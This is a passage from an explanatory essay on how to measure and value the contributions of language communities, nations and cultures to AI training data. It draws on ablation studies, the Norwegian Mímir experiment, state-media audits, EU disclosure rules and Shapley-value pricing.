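A model trained on little Meitei can still apply what it learned from other data, such as facts about the world, how questions and answers work, and perhaps the grammar of related languages. Biderman and colleagues note that English often makes up at least 90% of the training data where developers have released or described it, so a model has a great deal of other text to draw on when it handles a small language. An ablation doesn't count this transferred ability as part of the group's contribution, which seems right, since the group didn't supply it.

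Overlap between related languages makes a group's influence harder to measure. If a corpus contains Māori, Hawaiian and Tahitian, removing only the Māori text might barely affect the model's performance because the other two languages teach much of the same grammar. Each community could then be told that its own text hardly matters, although the model would do badly if all three were removed. A group's influence can also be underestimated if the software that sorts text by language misses some of the group's material, because the "model without S" would still have been trained on part of S.

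Text about a group by outsiders causes a similar problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing what Meitei speakers wrote about Manipur lowers a model's score on a local history test by 2 points, removing what outsiders wrote also lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 10. Either body of text can largely substitute for the other, so testing only one would miss most of the effect. Dividing the 10 points between the two is a question of valuation, for which economists often use Shapley values.

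The text to test depends on the claim. Speakers who ask for payment because they produced the data should test only what they wrote. Speakers who complain that the model gets their customs wrong should also test what outsiders wrote, because the mistakes may come from there.

### What proof by retraining costs

Even small experiments need many training runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), researchers measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples separately from a small model's training data. They trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, and did this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in all. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of only 67 million weights each, leaving out various groups of sentences, which took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips.

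Testing the three corpora in the invented example with five runs each would take 15 full training runs for a leading commercial model, which few claims could justify. A developer could instead run the ablation on much smaller models trained on the same mixture of data. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that data affects small and large models in related ways, but also a finding that the most influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the test. An ablation on small models is therefore decent evidence that a group's text matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in the large model.

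Matlin and colleagues suggest saving computation another way, by testing a change in the data only near the end of training. The developer would take a saved copy of the partly trained model and finish training it twice, once with the group's text and once without. This takes a fraction of the computation of a full run but misses whatever the model learned from the group earlier. Matlin and colleagues add that proof of a contribution never amounts to permission to use contested data, even when the group's text turns out to be useful.

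### What an outsider can do with a closed model

A claimant who can only send questions to a model can't calculate attribution scores, train the model further or remove anything from its corpus. The claimant can still test how well the model handles the group's language, which may be enough for a complaint about errors. They can also probe for memorised phrases, although safeguards in commercial products can hide them.

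A claimant can also run an ablation on a substitute, a small model trained on a public corpus. Dai and colleagues' models took a median of 23 hours on one chip, so 15 runs of that size would take about 350 hours, which a university could afford. The result would show what this kind of text does for the small model. It couldn't prove anything about the commercial model, but it would give a regulator good reason to ask the developer for its own figures.

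In the European Union, developers also have to publish something about their data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. It may not cover a specialised speech model such as Whisper. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what providers must disclose:

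- the kinds of data, such as text or audio, and the amount of each, chosen from three very broad ranges
- the names of large public datasets
- for scraped material, the crawlers, the collection period, a description of the content, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content (smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000)
- general descriptions of licensed data, users' data and data that other AI models generated
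- how the provider dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content

A newspaper group with a large website may well find its domain on the list, but a small community's radio station probably won't, because a site with little text is unlikely to reach the top 10%. If the community's members mostly write on large platforms, the summary would name the platform but not how much of its text they wrote. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mixture of sources, so nobody could use a summary to count the group's text, let alone estimate Δ(S).

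For domains that are not on the list, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. Providers don't have to answer, but a community with its own website should still ask. The Commission also mentions linguistic and cultural diversity as a reason for transparency, though mainly so that companies building on a model can judge how varied its data is.

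*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five public summaries of training content from the first months, up to 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of them had released updated models. The EU's AI Office could not yet take enforcement action, which was due to start on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

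Enforcement will be of limited help to groups, because the AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly, not whether it used a particular work. To learn how much of its text a model was trained on, a group will usually need the developer's cooperation or a court order. It should ask for a count of that text, the rule the developer used to recognise it, and the results of any ablation the developer has already run.

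## What the measurements show for nations, languages and cultures

Most groups will never persuade a developer to run an ablation for them. But researchers have used models they could train or inspect themselves to measure the effects of text or speech from particular nations, languages and cultures. One of the most thorough of these studies began because the Norwegian government had to decide whether to compensate authors and publishers.

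### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rightsholders told the government they were worried about developers training language models on their material, and demanded compensation if that happened. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library for evidence to inform a compensation scheme, and the library set up the Mímir project with two universities. According to de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, the library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, so it could run an experiment that few other institutions could.

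The researchers built two corpora. The base corpus has 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia articles, computer code, public reports, works out of copyright and some newspapers whose owners had agreed to their use in language technology. The extended corpus has 82 billion words. It adds 26 billion words from books and newspapers that publishers control, along with more English, Swedish, Danish and Icelandic text to keep the balance between languages the same.

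They trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each:

- Four core models took 64,000 training steps each. Two started from random weights, one on each corpus. The other two started from Mistral 7B, a finished model that had learned mostly from English.
- Nine models began as copies of the base model and trained for 10,000 further steps, each on a different selection of publishers' text.
- Four were versions of the core models that received extra training on nearly 5,000 written instructions with answers.

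They then tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, translating and summarising, and added up the scores. These are some of the average gains over the base model:

| Publishers' text added | Words (billions) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
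| Original Norwegian books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

The top row compares the two core models that started from random weights. It is the fairest comparison because both trained for 64,000 steps, but the base model trained on its corpus about three times and the extended model on its larger one about twice. Some of the 6.73% may therefore come from more varied text rather than anything special about professional writing. A third model trained with as much extra ordinary Norwegian text would have settled this, but there may not be that much to add.

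The models in the other rows trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, or about 16% longer, and no model trained for 10,000 more steps on the base corpus for comparison. Part of each gain could come from the longer training, or from the publishers' text coming last, when text has more influence. Longer training doesn't guarantee a better score, because the fiction model had the same extra steps and got worse. Comparing these models with one another is safer than comparing them with the base model.

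Newspapers raised the score more than nonfiction books did, although they contained fewer words. A source's measured contribution also depends on what else is in the corpus. Nonfiction books raised the score by 3.22% on their own, but adding them to newspapers raised the gain only from 6.37% to 6.52%. A publisher of nonfiction could cite the first result and a developer the second, a gain of 0.15 points. Neither is quite right as a measure of the books' contribution, because the model trained on both sources had no more training steps and so read less of each. The researchers also trained each model only once, and a difference of 0.15 points could easily be chance.

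The results are unfavorable to novelists, but the tests weren't designed for fiction. The fiction model wrote more varied text than the others, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and understanding of plots. A fair test of what a model learns from novels would have to include what novels do well.

Starting from Mistral 7B almost removed the effect of the publishers' text, and the researchers did not test whether the remaining difference was statistically significant. Those models generally outperformed the ones that started from random weights. Training on instructions also narrowed the gap between the corpora.

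The researchers offer two explanations for the small gain. Mistral 7B may already have learned so much from other text that more of any kind added little. Or it may have already learned from similar Norwegian material, which can't be ruled out because its developer has not published its training data. If the first explanation is right, Norwegian publishers have little to sell to a developer that already has a strong model. If the second is right, the developer may have used their work without paying, and that is why the gain was small. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and de la Rosa and colleagues now regard starting from a model with undisclosed training data as a design flaw.

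When the researchers presented the results, some rightsholders demanded that the agreements covering newspapers in the base corpus be reinterpreted to account for generative AI, so the project could not publish its base models. It removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, then trained new models and released them under a permissive licence. The new models performed about as well as the old ones.

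### Chinese state media

A general score like Mímir's shows little about how a model describes a particular country. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in Nature in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examine whether governments that control the press also influence how language models describe them. Most of their six studies are about China.

They first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for Chinese state-coordinated text, which the state scripts or curates. They looked for documents that shared five-word sequences with scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

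Much of this text appears outside official websites. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Brandon Stewart, describing how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the wider information environment. A developer that blocked the official sites would still collect many of the copies.

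Companies that sell models rarely let outsiders search their training data, so the second study used memorisation as indirect evidence of what the data contained. The researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed them 3–10% of the time, which matched or exceeded the rate for general Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on this media, but not that it affected their political answers.

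In the third study, researchers tested that directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on scripted news, other state media or general Chinese web text. Almost 80% of the time, a model trained on as few as 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably to the government than the original model did. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

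In this study, scripted news had more effect on the model's answers than other state media, which had more effect than general Chinese text, so the shift doesn't come merely from training on more Chinese. It also carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly those with similar writing systems. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, the researchers describe asking the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model said it was before the extra training, but afterwards said that China was a democratic country.

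They also warn that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. The 6,400 articles came at the end of training, while a commercial developer would scatter such text through a very large corpus. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of this text can change political answers, and which kind changes them most, but not how much of any commercial model's behaviour comes from state media.

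The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer came from which language, compared answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance, so the model wasn't simply more polite in Chinese. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea.

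The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press is less free, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference, and sometimes answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also differ in how much text their languages have online, or in how carefully developers tune models to speak them.

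The researchers say that none of the studies could prove the claim on its own, and that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and the findings held. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that they are still unsure whether future systems will be more sensitive to state media.

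Together, the studies provide strong evidence that state media affects models' political answers, but no reliable estimate of the size of the effect in commercial models. They also show why a text's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its influence. State-coordinated text makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but its share can be more than ten times higher in the narrower body of text relevant to a question about a Chinese leader.

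The result is awkward for collective claims because, if a nation deserved payment according to how strongly its media shaped a model, a government that scripts the news would have one of the best cases. Chinese speakers have a better complaint when they ask a model about politics and get an official line with no indication of its source. They didn't write the text and aren't asking for payment, but they have good reason to want developers to disclose how much state-coordinated text they use and to test their models in Chinese as well as English.

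### State media across 114 languages

China has so much other text online that its state media is diluted, but in some smaller languages a few state-backed outlets supply a considerable part of all available text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, an audit published in October. They matched an existing list of the world's state and public media to web addresses, then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora for training language models. This produced 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

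"State media" is a broad label here. It includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets that a government controls. The audit therefore gives two figures for each language, the share of web pages that come from state media and the part of that share that comes from controlled outlets:

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
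|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

More than a sixth of the Uyghur pages come from state media, and over half of those come from outlets that a government controls. China's government may not be responsible for all of them, since the list also classes American broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as controlled. But a Uyghur association worried about what models learn about its people has reason to ask which outlets a developer's Uyghur text came from. The Māori pages from state media all come from independent outlets. Māori communities don't necessarily control that text, because an outlet can be independent of the government without answering to an iwi.

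In the audit, state media accounts for only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora, and the audit counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Most of the gap probably comes from republished copies. If so, the audit also understates the amount of state-written text in other languages, at least where websites routinely repeat official wording.

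The audit also found that controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages in the crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by 2025. The share rose abruptly twice. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers, while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

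The 93% is less alarming for two reasons. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. More importantly, all state media made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. English-language models have plenty of other journalism to learn from, although Li and colleagues point out that state media is usually free to read and may carry more weight than its page count suggests.

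The later shift matters for groups that want to refuse. A public broadcaster has good reasons to block crawlers, and doing so is one of the few means of control that law and technology offer. But when many independent outlets block crawlers and the controlled ones don't, the remaining news tilts towards governments. In English the effect on a model is probably small. In a language like Māori, where independent outlets supply about one page in fifteen, their withdrawal could matter much more, because web text in small languages is often scarce and poor. Speakers who want models to represent them well may therefore have an interest in those outlets' decisions, even though each outlet is free to decide for itself.

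None of these figures measures influence. The researchers compared the content of some articles and found, for example, that Russian outlets wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Showing that a model has learned either framing would still require testing the model.

The paper also tests retrieval, which is separate from training. The operator connects a model to a database, and the model reads relevant articles before it answers. The researchers connected four models to their collection and asked about 251 disputed territories. In 8 of 16 settings, the models agreed with Wikipedia less often than they did without any articles, and in only 2 they agreed more often. Answers to the same question in different languages differed most when a model read only the English-language articles from the country associated with the question's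 language.

This is useful evidence about chatbots that search the news, but it doesn't show what training on state media does, because the articles never changed the models' weights. An operator who finds that a source distorts answers can delete it from the database, which is much easier than removing a learned pattern.

### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

Political text has an identifiable source, but most of what a model knows about a culture comes from scattered mentions by all sorts of people. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced some of this knowledge back to documents. They used OLMo-7B, a language model whose whole training corpus is open to search. Their method works as follows:

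1. Ask the model to complete a sentence about what a neighbour from a given culture probably likes to eat or is probably wearing. Repeat this 300 times for each culture and topic, and collect the foods and clothes that the model names.
2. For each item, find the training documents that connect it to the culture. A document counts if the two appear fairly close together and it mentions that culture at least as often as all others combined. If they appear within two sentences of each other, half as often is enough.
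3. Divide the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item.
4. Compare the result across the cultures for which the model named the item. If one culture's figure is far above the rest (at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average), treat the item as something the model learned to associate with that culture.

Biryani passes this test, but roast turkey fails because no culture's figure for it stands out from the others. The researchers call items that pass "memorised", but these are learned associations, not memorised text.

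By this method, 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct clothes had a traceable link to a culture. But on average, only about 4% of the model's answers about food and under 1% of its answers about clothing contained an item with such a link to the culture in question. For food, the share ranged from 42% for Mexico to zero for Trinidad. Most answers named things like chicken, rice, jeans or shirts, which the model offered for at least half of the 110 cultures.

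The model learned more food and clothing associations for cultures that appear in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For 65 of the 110 cultures, it learned no clothing associations. It often used items from better-documented cultures instead, for example by describing a Korean neighbour in a kimono. The fewer food-related documents a culture had, the more often the model gave it another culture's dishes.

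The method seems reasonably sound. When the researchers asked people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture, the answers agreed fairly well with the traced associations, better for clothing than for food. Some of the disagreements made sense. For example, the documents link the business suit to Japan, although people wouldn't call it Japanese dress.

However, the researchers did not retrain the model without the documents, so they show a correlation, not the effect of removing them. They also studied only one model family, and larger models trained on more text may well learn more about the cultures that OLMo-7B did not cover.

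The main limitation for collective claims is that the method counts documents about a culture, whoever wrote them. A Korean organisation could use the results to support a complaint that a model confuses Korean dress with Japanese, but not to show that the model learned anything from Koreans. The worst-served cultures also have the weakest case for payment as contributors, because a developer owes Trinidadians nothing for their clothing if its model learned nothing about it. They can instead complain that the model serves them badly, and a small number of documents strengthens that complaint.

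### What small languages gain from other languages

In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) tested how much of a speech recognition model's ability in a small language was supplied by that language's speakers. The test covered 50 languages with little data, including Meitei. Zolkepli measured the character error rate, which is the share of characters a model gets wrong, and weighted each language equally in the average.

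He first tested 28 existing multilingual models as their developers had released them. Then he fine-tuned 24 of them on at most 1,000 short recordings per language, which averaged about 98 minutes. Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model that OpenAI trained partly on Māori audio, got 50.3% of characters wrong before fine-tuning and 13.5% after. The best fine-tuned model got 9.5% wrong. More than a third of its words still contained a mistake, so a person would have to correct the transcripts.

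To find out what the other languages' data contributed, Zolkepli trained models of the same designs on the same recordings but started them from random weights. They remained at least 60 percentage points behind. If that gap holds for Whisper large-v3, the results look like this:

| What the model learned from | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Its original training data only | 50.3% |
| The 50 languages' new recordings only | at least 73.5% |
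| Both | 13.5% |

The speakers' recordings removed almost three quarters of the errors, but the developer can truthfully reply that the recordings would have been nearly useless without the model's earlier training. Leaving out the recordings raises the error rate by about 37 points, and leaving out the earlier training raises it by at least 60. The two increases add up to more than the whole improvement over a model that gets every character wrong, because much of the ability exists only when a model has both. Anyone dividing the credit has to decide how to treat that joint part.

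Whisper's original training data already included 17 of the 50 languages. But fine-tuning also reduced errors in the 12 languages that are not on any model's list of supported languages. Before fine-tuning, every model got at least 46% of characters wrong in those languages. Afterwards, the best model got 11.7% wrong.

More training data helped, but not in proportion to the amount added. One small model, Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, started with 60.9% of characters wrong. With 25 recordings per language it reached 39.3%, and with up to 1,000 it reached 18.2%, so the first 25 recordings accounted for about half of the total gain. Across languages, the number of recordings was almost unrelated to how well the models did. Languages whose recordings had many speakers and short clips were harder than those with few speakers and long clips. Meitei has an unusual advantage in this test, because the people in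 its test recordings also speak in its training recordings.

Fine-tuning also made the typical model worse at English, Spanish, French and German, raising its character error rate by 5.7 points. Adding a small language to an existing product may therefore make it worse for current users, although Zolkepli found that training a few added weights instead of the whole model reduced this forgetting for two of three models.

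These results come from speech, and languages affect one another differently in text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to measure this. Suppose that a model trained on one language needs d tokens to reach a certain error, and that a model trained half on that language and half on another needs b tokens in total. Their transfer score is

(2d − b) / d

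If d is 42 billion tokens and b is 84 billion, the score is zero. The bilingual model was trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, as many as the monolingual model, so the second language made no difference. If b is 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and the bilingual model needed a quarter less target-language text. A negative score means that the bilingual model needed more target-language text than the monolingual one.

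English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more often than any other language. Related languages such as Spanish and Catalan also helped each other. But the average transfer score was negative, even for pairs that share a script, and pairs with different scripts scored lower. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so the score for any one pair may be inaccurate.

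This seems to contradict Zolkepli, but the experiments started with different amounts of data. His small languages had about an hour and a half of speech each, so nearly everything else a model had learned was useful. In the ATLAS experiments, the target language had far more training text, and a second language competed with it for room in a model of limited size. The interference also declined as models grew. Other people's data is therefore likely to matter most to communities with the least data of their own. Those are also the communities for which a developer can most easily argue that the model's abilities came from somebody else's data.

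### Two per cent of a corpus

One experiment shows how much the answer depends on which ability is measured. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that models learn to connect languages from documents that mix them. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English paired with French, German or Spanish, then trained the same models again without the documents that contained both languages, about 2% of the corpus.

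The model's average BLEU score, which measures translation quality, fell from 22.3 to 9.8. When given a sample of English sentences to translate into German, it wrote German only 44% of the time, down from 87%, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When it did write German, it often lost details, for example by translating "kids" as the German word for "family".

Other abilities hardly changed. Scores on one test of question answering across languages fell by about a tenth, while scores on another stayed stable. Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have concluded that the bilingual documents didn't matter.

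The researchers then restored one type of bilingual document at a time. Parallel texts, in which a passage appears alongside its translation, made up about 14% of these documents. Examples include dictionaries, translated websites and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Restoring only the parallel texts raised the translation score to 20.2, close to the original. The largest type, at 72%, was documents that mix languages without translating, such as forum discussions. Restoring only these raised the score to 12.4. Parallel texts made up roughly 0.3% of the whole corpus but accounted for most of the models' ability to translate.

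The models were small and the languages were large European ones, so the exact figures may not apply to Meitei or Māori. But the Norwegian and Chinese results show a similar pattern. Publishers' text improved a Norwegian model's general score by less than 7%, and hardly at all when the model had already been trained on English. A few thousand scripted articles, however, changed most of another model's answers about Chinese politics. The evidence suggests that a group's data can have a large effect on some behaviours and a much smaller one on general ability, and that neither effect is proportional to the group's share of the corpus.

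A group that claims to have made a model generally better will therefore usually have a weak case, unless it can show that the model has learned little else. A group that can name a particular behaviour may have a strong case, even if it supplied very little text. Translators, for example, could cite the experiment by Shao and colleagues as good evidence that work like theirs teaches models to translate. A fee for each bilingual document would help them little, since it would pay five times as much in total for the mixed-language documents, which contributed far less.

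## Working out what a group's data is worth

Translators may be able to show that text like theirs taught a model to translate, but they still have to put a price on it. So does any group that asks for money because of what it contributed. The argument for paying such a group is short:

1. The group's data gave a model an ability, or greatly improved one.
2. People who help to make something valuable deserve a share of its value.
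3. The developer therefore owes the group a share.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, trace much of the value of AI products to the labour of people who produce data. They also give a practical reason to pay them. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition drives its price towards zero, and journalists and researchers who earn nothing from their work will produce less of it. This is a strong reason to pay newspapers, because reporting is expensive, but a weak one to pay a language community, whose members will keep talking whether or not anyone pays them. The community's demand therefore has to rest on fairness.

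The second step is the weak point because people also profit from what they learn from one another without paying. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue that developers should pay for training data, but they acknowledge this objection, giving the example of an engineer who wins a promotion thanks to a blog post and owes the blogger nothing.

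In June 2025 two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person. Judge Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Both judges were applying copyright law, but Chhabria's reasoning suggests that the argument from contribution is strongest when a model competes with the people whose data trained it. Models compete with translators and nurses but not with most Māori speakers, although a company that sells Māori transcription may compete with Te Hiku Media.

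### Why similar people's data sells for so little

The price people could get for their data would be too low a measure of the share, as *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains. In its example, a platform gains 1 unit from knowing a user well, and two users have almost identical tastes. The first user values privacy at 0.5 and the second at, say, 3.

1. The platform can afford to pay the first user more than 0.5, so the first user is willing to sell.
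2. The platform now knows almost everything about the second user as well. That user has little left to protect and will sell for next to nothing.
3. The second user's data in turn reveals the first user, who can no longer hold out for 0.5 either.

The platform pays about zero for both users' data and gains 2 units, while the users lose 3.5 between them. Economists call the effect of one person's disclosure on other people a data externality. Competition between platforms doesn't remove it and may make things worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that accepting the low price is rational, given what others have already disclosed, so telling people what their data is worth would not help them charge more.

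Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. This would protect those other people's privacy, but it wouldn't help speakers who want payment for data used to train a speech model, because the developer wants to buy what their speech has in common.

In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) model a company that buys data from N consumers and sells it to a producer, which uses it to set prices. The company pays each consumer only for what that person's data adds. If it collects the data without names, each payment shrinks towards zero as N grows and the total stays below a fixed ceiling, while the company's profit grows in proportion to N. When consumers are similar enough, a large dataset can cost less in total than a small one.

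If the data identifies individuals, they can still get paid, because each person can reveal something that nobody else can. A model that holds only learned patterns is more like anonymous data. Anonymity protects the people in the data, but it also takes away most of their power to charge for it. Bergemann and colleagues describe shoppers and a single buyer, so their results don't give a price for a language. But this loss of bargaining power arises whenever people resemble one another, as speakers of a language do.

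### A thousand speakers and one vowel

Suppose a developer wants to learn one number about how a group speaks, such as the average length of a vowel. Variance, the average squared error of the developer's best guess, measures the developer's uncertainty and starts at 1. Each of 1,000 speakers supplies a recording. Speakers and microphones differ, so each recording gives the right number plus noise with a variance of 100.

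Precision, the inverse of variance, simply adds up if the noise in each recording is independent. It starts at 1 and grows by 1/100 with each recording. After n recordings the variance is 1/(1 + n/100), so the recordings have reduced it by

V(n) = 1 − 1/(1 + n/100) = n/(100 + n)

With all 1,000 recordings, the variance falls to 1/11 and V is 0.909. Removing one recording lowers V by only 0.0000827. A thousand such marginal contributions add up to 0.083, about an eleventh of V for the full set. On its own, that recording would have reduced the variance by 0.0099, about 120 times its marginal contribution to the full set.

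A developer that bargains with the speakers will lose the following if some of them withdraw:

| Speakers who withdraw | Loss to the developer | Share of the total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.076 | 8% |
| 900 | 0.409 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 100% |

An association that represents half the group can threaten to withdraw only 8% of the data's value. A group has to organise nearly all its members to get a price close to the full value of its data.

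If a second group of 1,000 people joins and their speech follows the same pattern, the two groups together reduce the variance by 2,000/2,100, or 0.952. The first group's marginal contribution falls to 0.952 − 0.909 = 0.043, although its recordings have not changed.

### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain that doesn't treat everyone as the last to arrive. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with the improvement on arrival. The Shapley value is a contributor's average credit over all possible orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the formula for contributor i:

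φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is a set of contributors that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the data of everyone in S. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the contributors in which the members of S, and no one else, come before i.

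This is the only rule that distributes the whole value, treats identical contributors alike, gives nothing to those who never improve any combination they join, and ensures that the values for separate tasks can be added together. In the vowel example, each speaker gets 0.909/1,000, or 0.000909, which is eleven times the marginal contribution.

The rule also works for the invented test on Manipur's history, where removing either the speakers' text or the outsiders' text lowered the score by 2 points and removing both lowered it by 10. Whichever text is added first raises the score by 8 points and the other raises it by 2, so each is credited with the average, 5. Marginal contributions would account for only 4 of the 10 points.

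When sources need each other, their marginal contributions add up to more than the total improvement. In Zolkepli's experiment with small languages, the marginal contributions of the speakers' recordings and of Whisper's earlier training add up to about 97 points, but the total improvement was 86.5. The Shapley value gives the recordings at most 32 of those 86.5 points and the earlier training the rest.

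So far the example has given the developer nothing, although there would be no model without its computers and engineers. Suppose the developer counts as a contributor without whom the other contributions are worth nothing. If the 1,000 speakers then count separately, the developer's Shapley value is about 0.76, and the speakers share the remaining 0.149. If they count as one body, the developer and the group get 0.455 each. The speakers therefore get about three times as much when they act together, even under a rule designed to be fair.

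*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to divide royalties among copyright owners. For each picture or text that a model generates, the value v(S) of a dataset S is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained only on S would have generated the same output. In one test, the copyright owners were stand-ins for Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the painter whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share. This is promising for groups because it gives credit for style, which copyright does not protect.

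The method has limits that affect most groups. Exact values require a model for every combination of sources, or about a million models for 20 sources, though researchers can estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which sources could be added. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because a very small source's share would be tiny and noisy. When they asked the model for content unrelated to any of the owners, the shares came out nearly equal. The shares always add up to one, so somebody has to decide separately whether the owners deserve any royalty for that content.

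Copies also cause a problem, because if a website reposts a community's archive, the ordinary Shapley value splits the credit between them. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes a version that follows the documented order of production, so the original keeps its full value and an exact copy gets nothing. This works well for reposting but would be unfair to two independent communities that speak the same language, since whichever reached the internet first would get 0.909 and the other 0.043.

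### Paying by the word or by the hour

A developer could avoid all this calculation by dividing money according to each group's share of the tokens, and anyone with the corpus could check the result. If OpenAI set aside $100 million for Whisper's audio, Māori would get 0.2%, or about $200,000. But this rule would pay groups for volume, which doesn't always match how much their data improves a model. The Norwegian experiment found that newspapers improved a model more than nonfiction books did, even though the books contained more words. The rule would also reward anyone who filled the web with repetitive text.

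Another approach ignores the model's performance and values the data at its replacement cost, which is what a developer would have to spend to obtain equally useful data from scratch. Kandpal and Raffel estimate this from labour, assuming that people write 30 words a minute and earn 3.85 dollars an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about 2,140 dollars per million words. By this estimate, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, producing the training text would cost at least ten times as much as training the model, and for most of them no more than a thousand times as much. For GPT-4 the ratio was about 300.

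The figures are deliberately low. The method prices the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition. Even so, paying for the training text would take more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies studied, and more than the full annual revenue at three of them.

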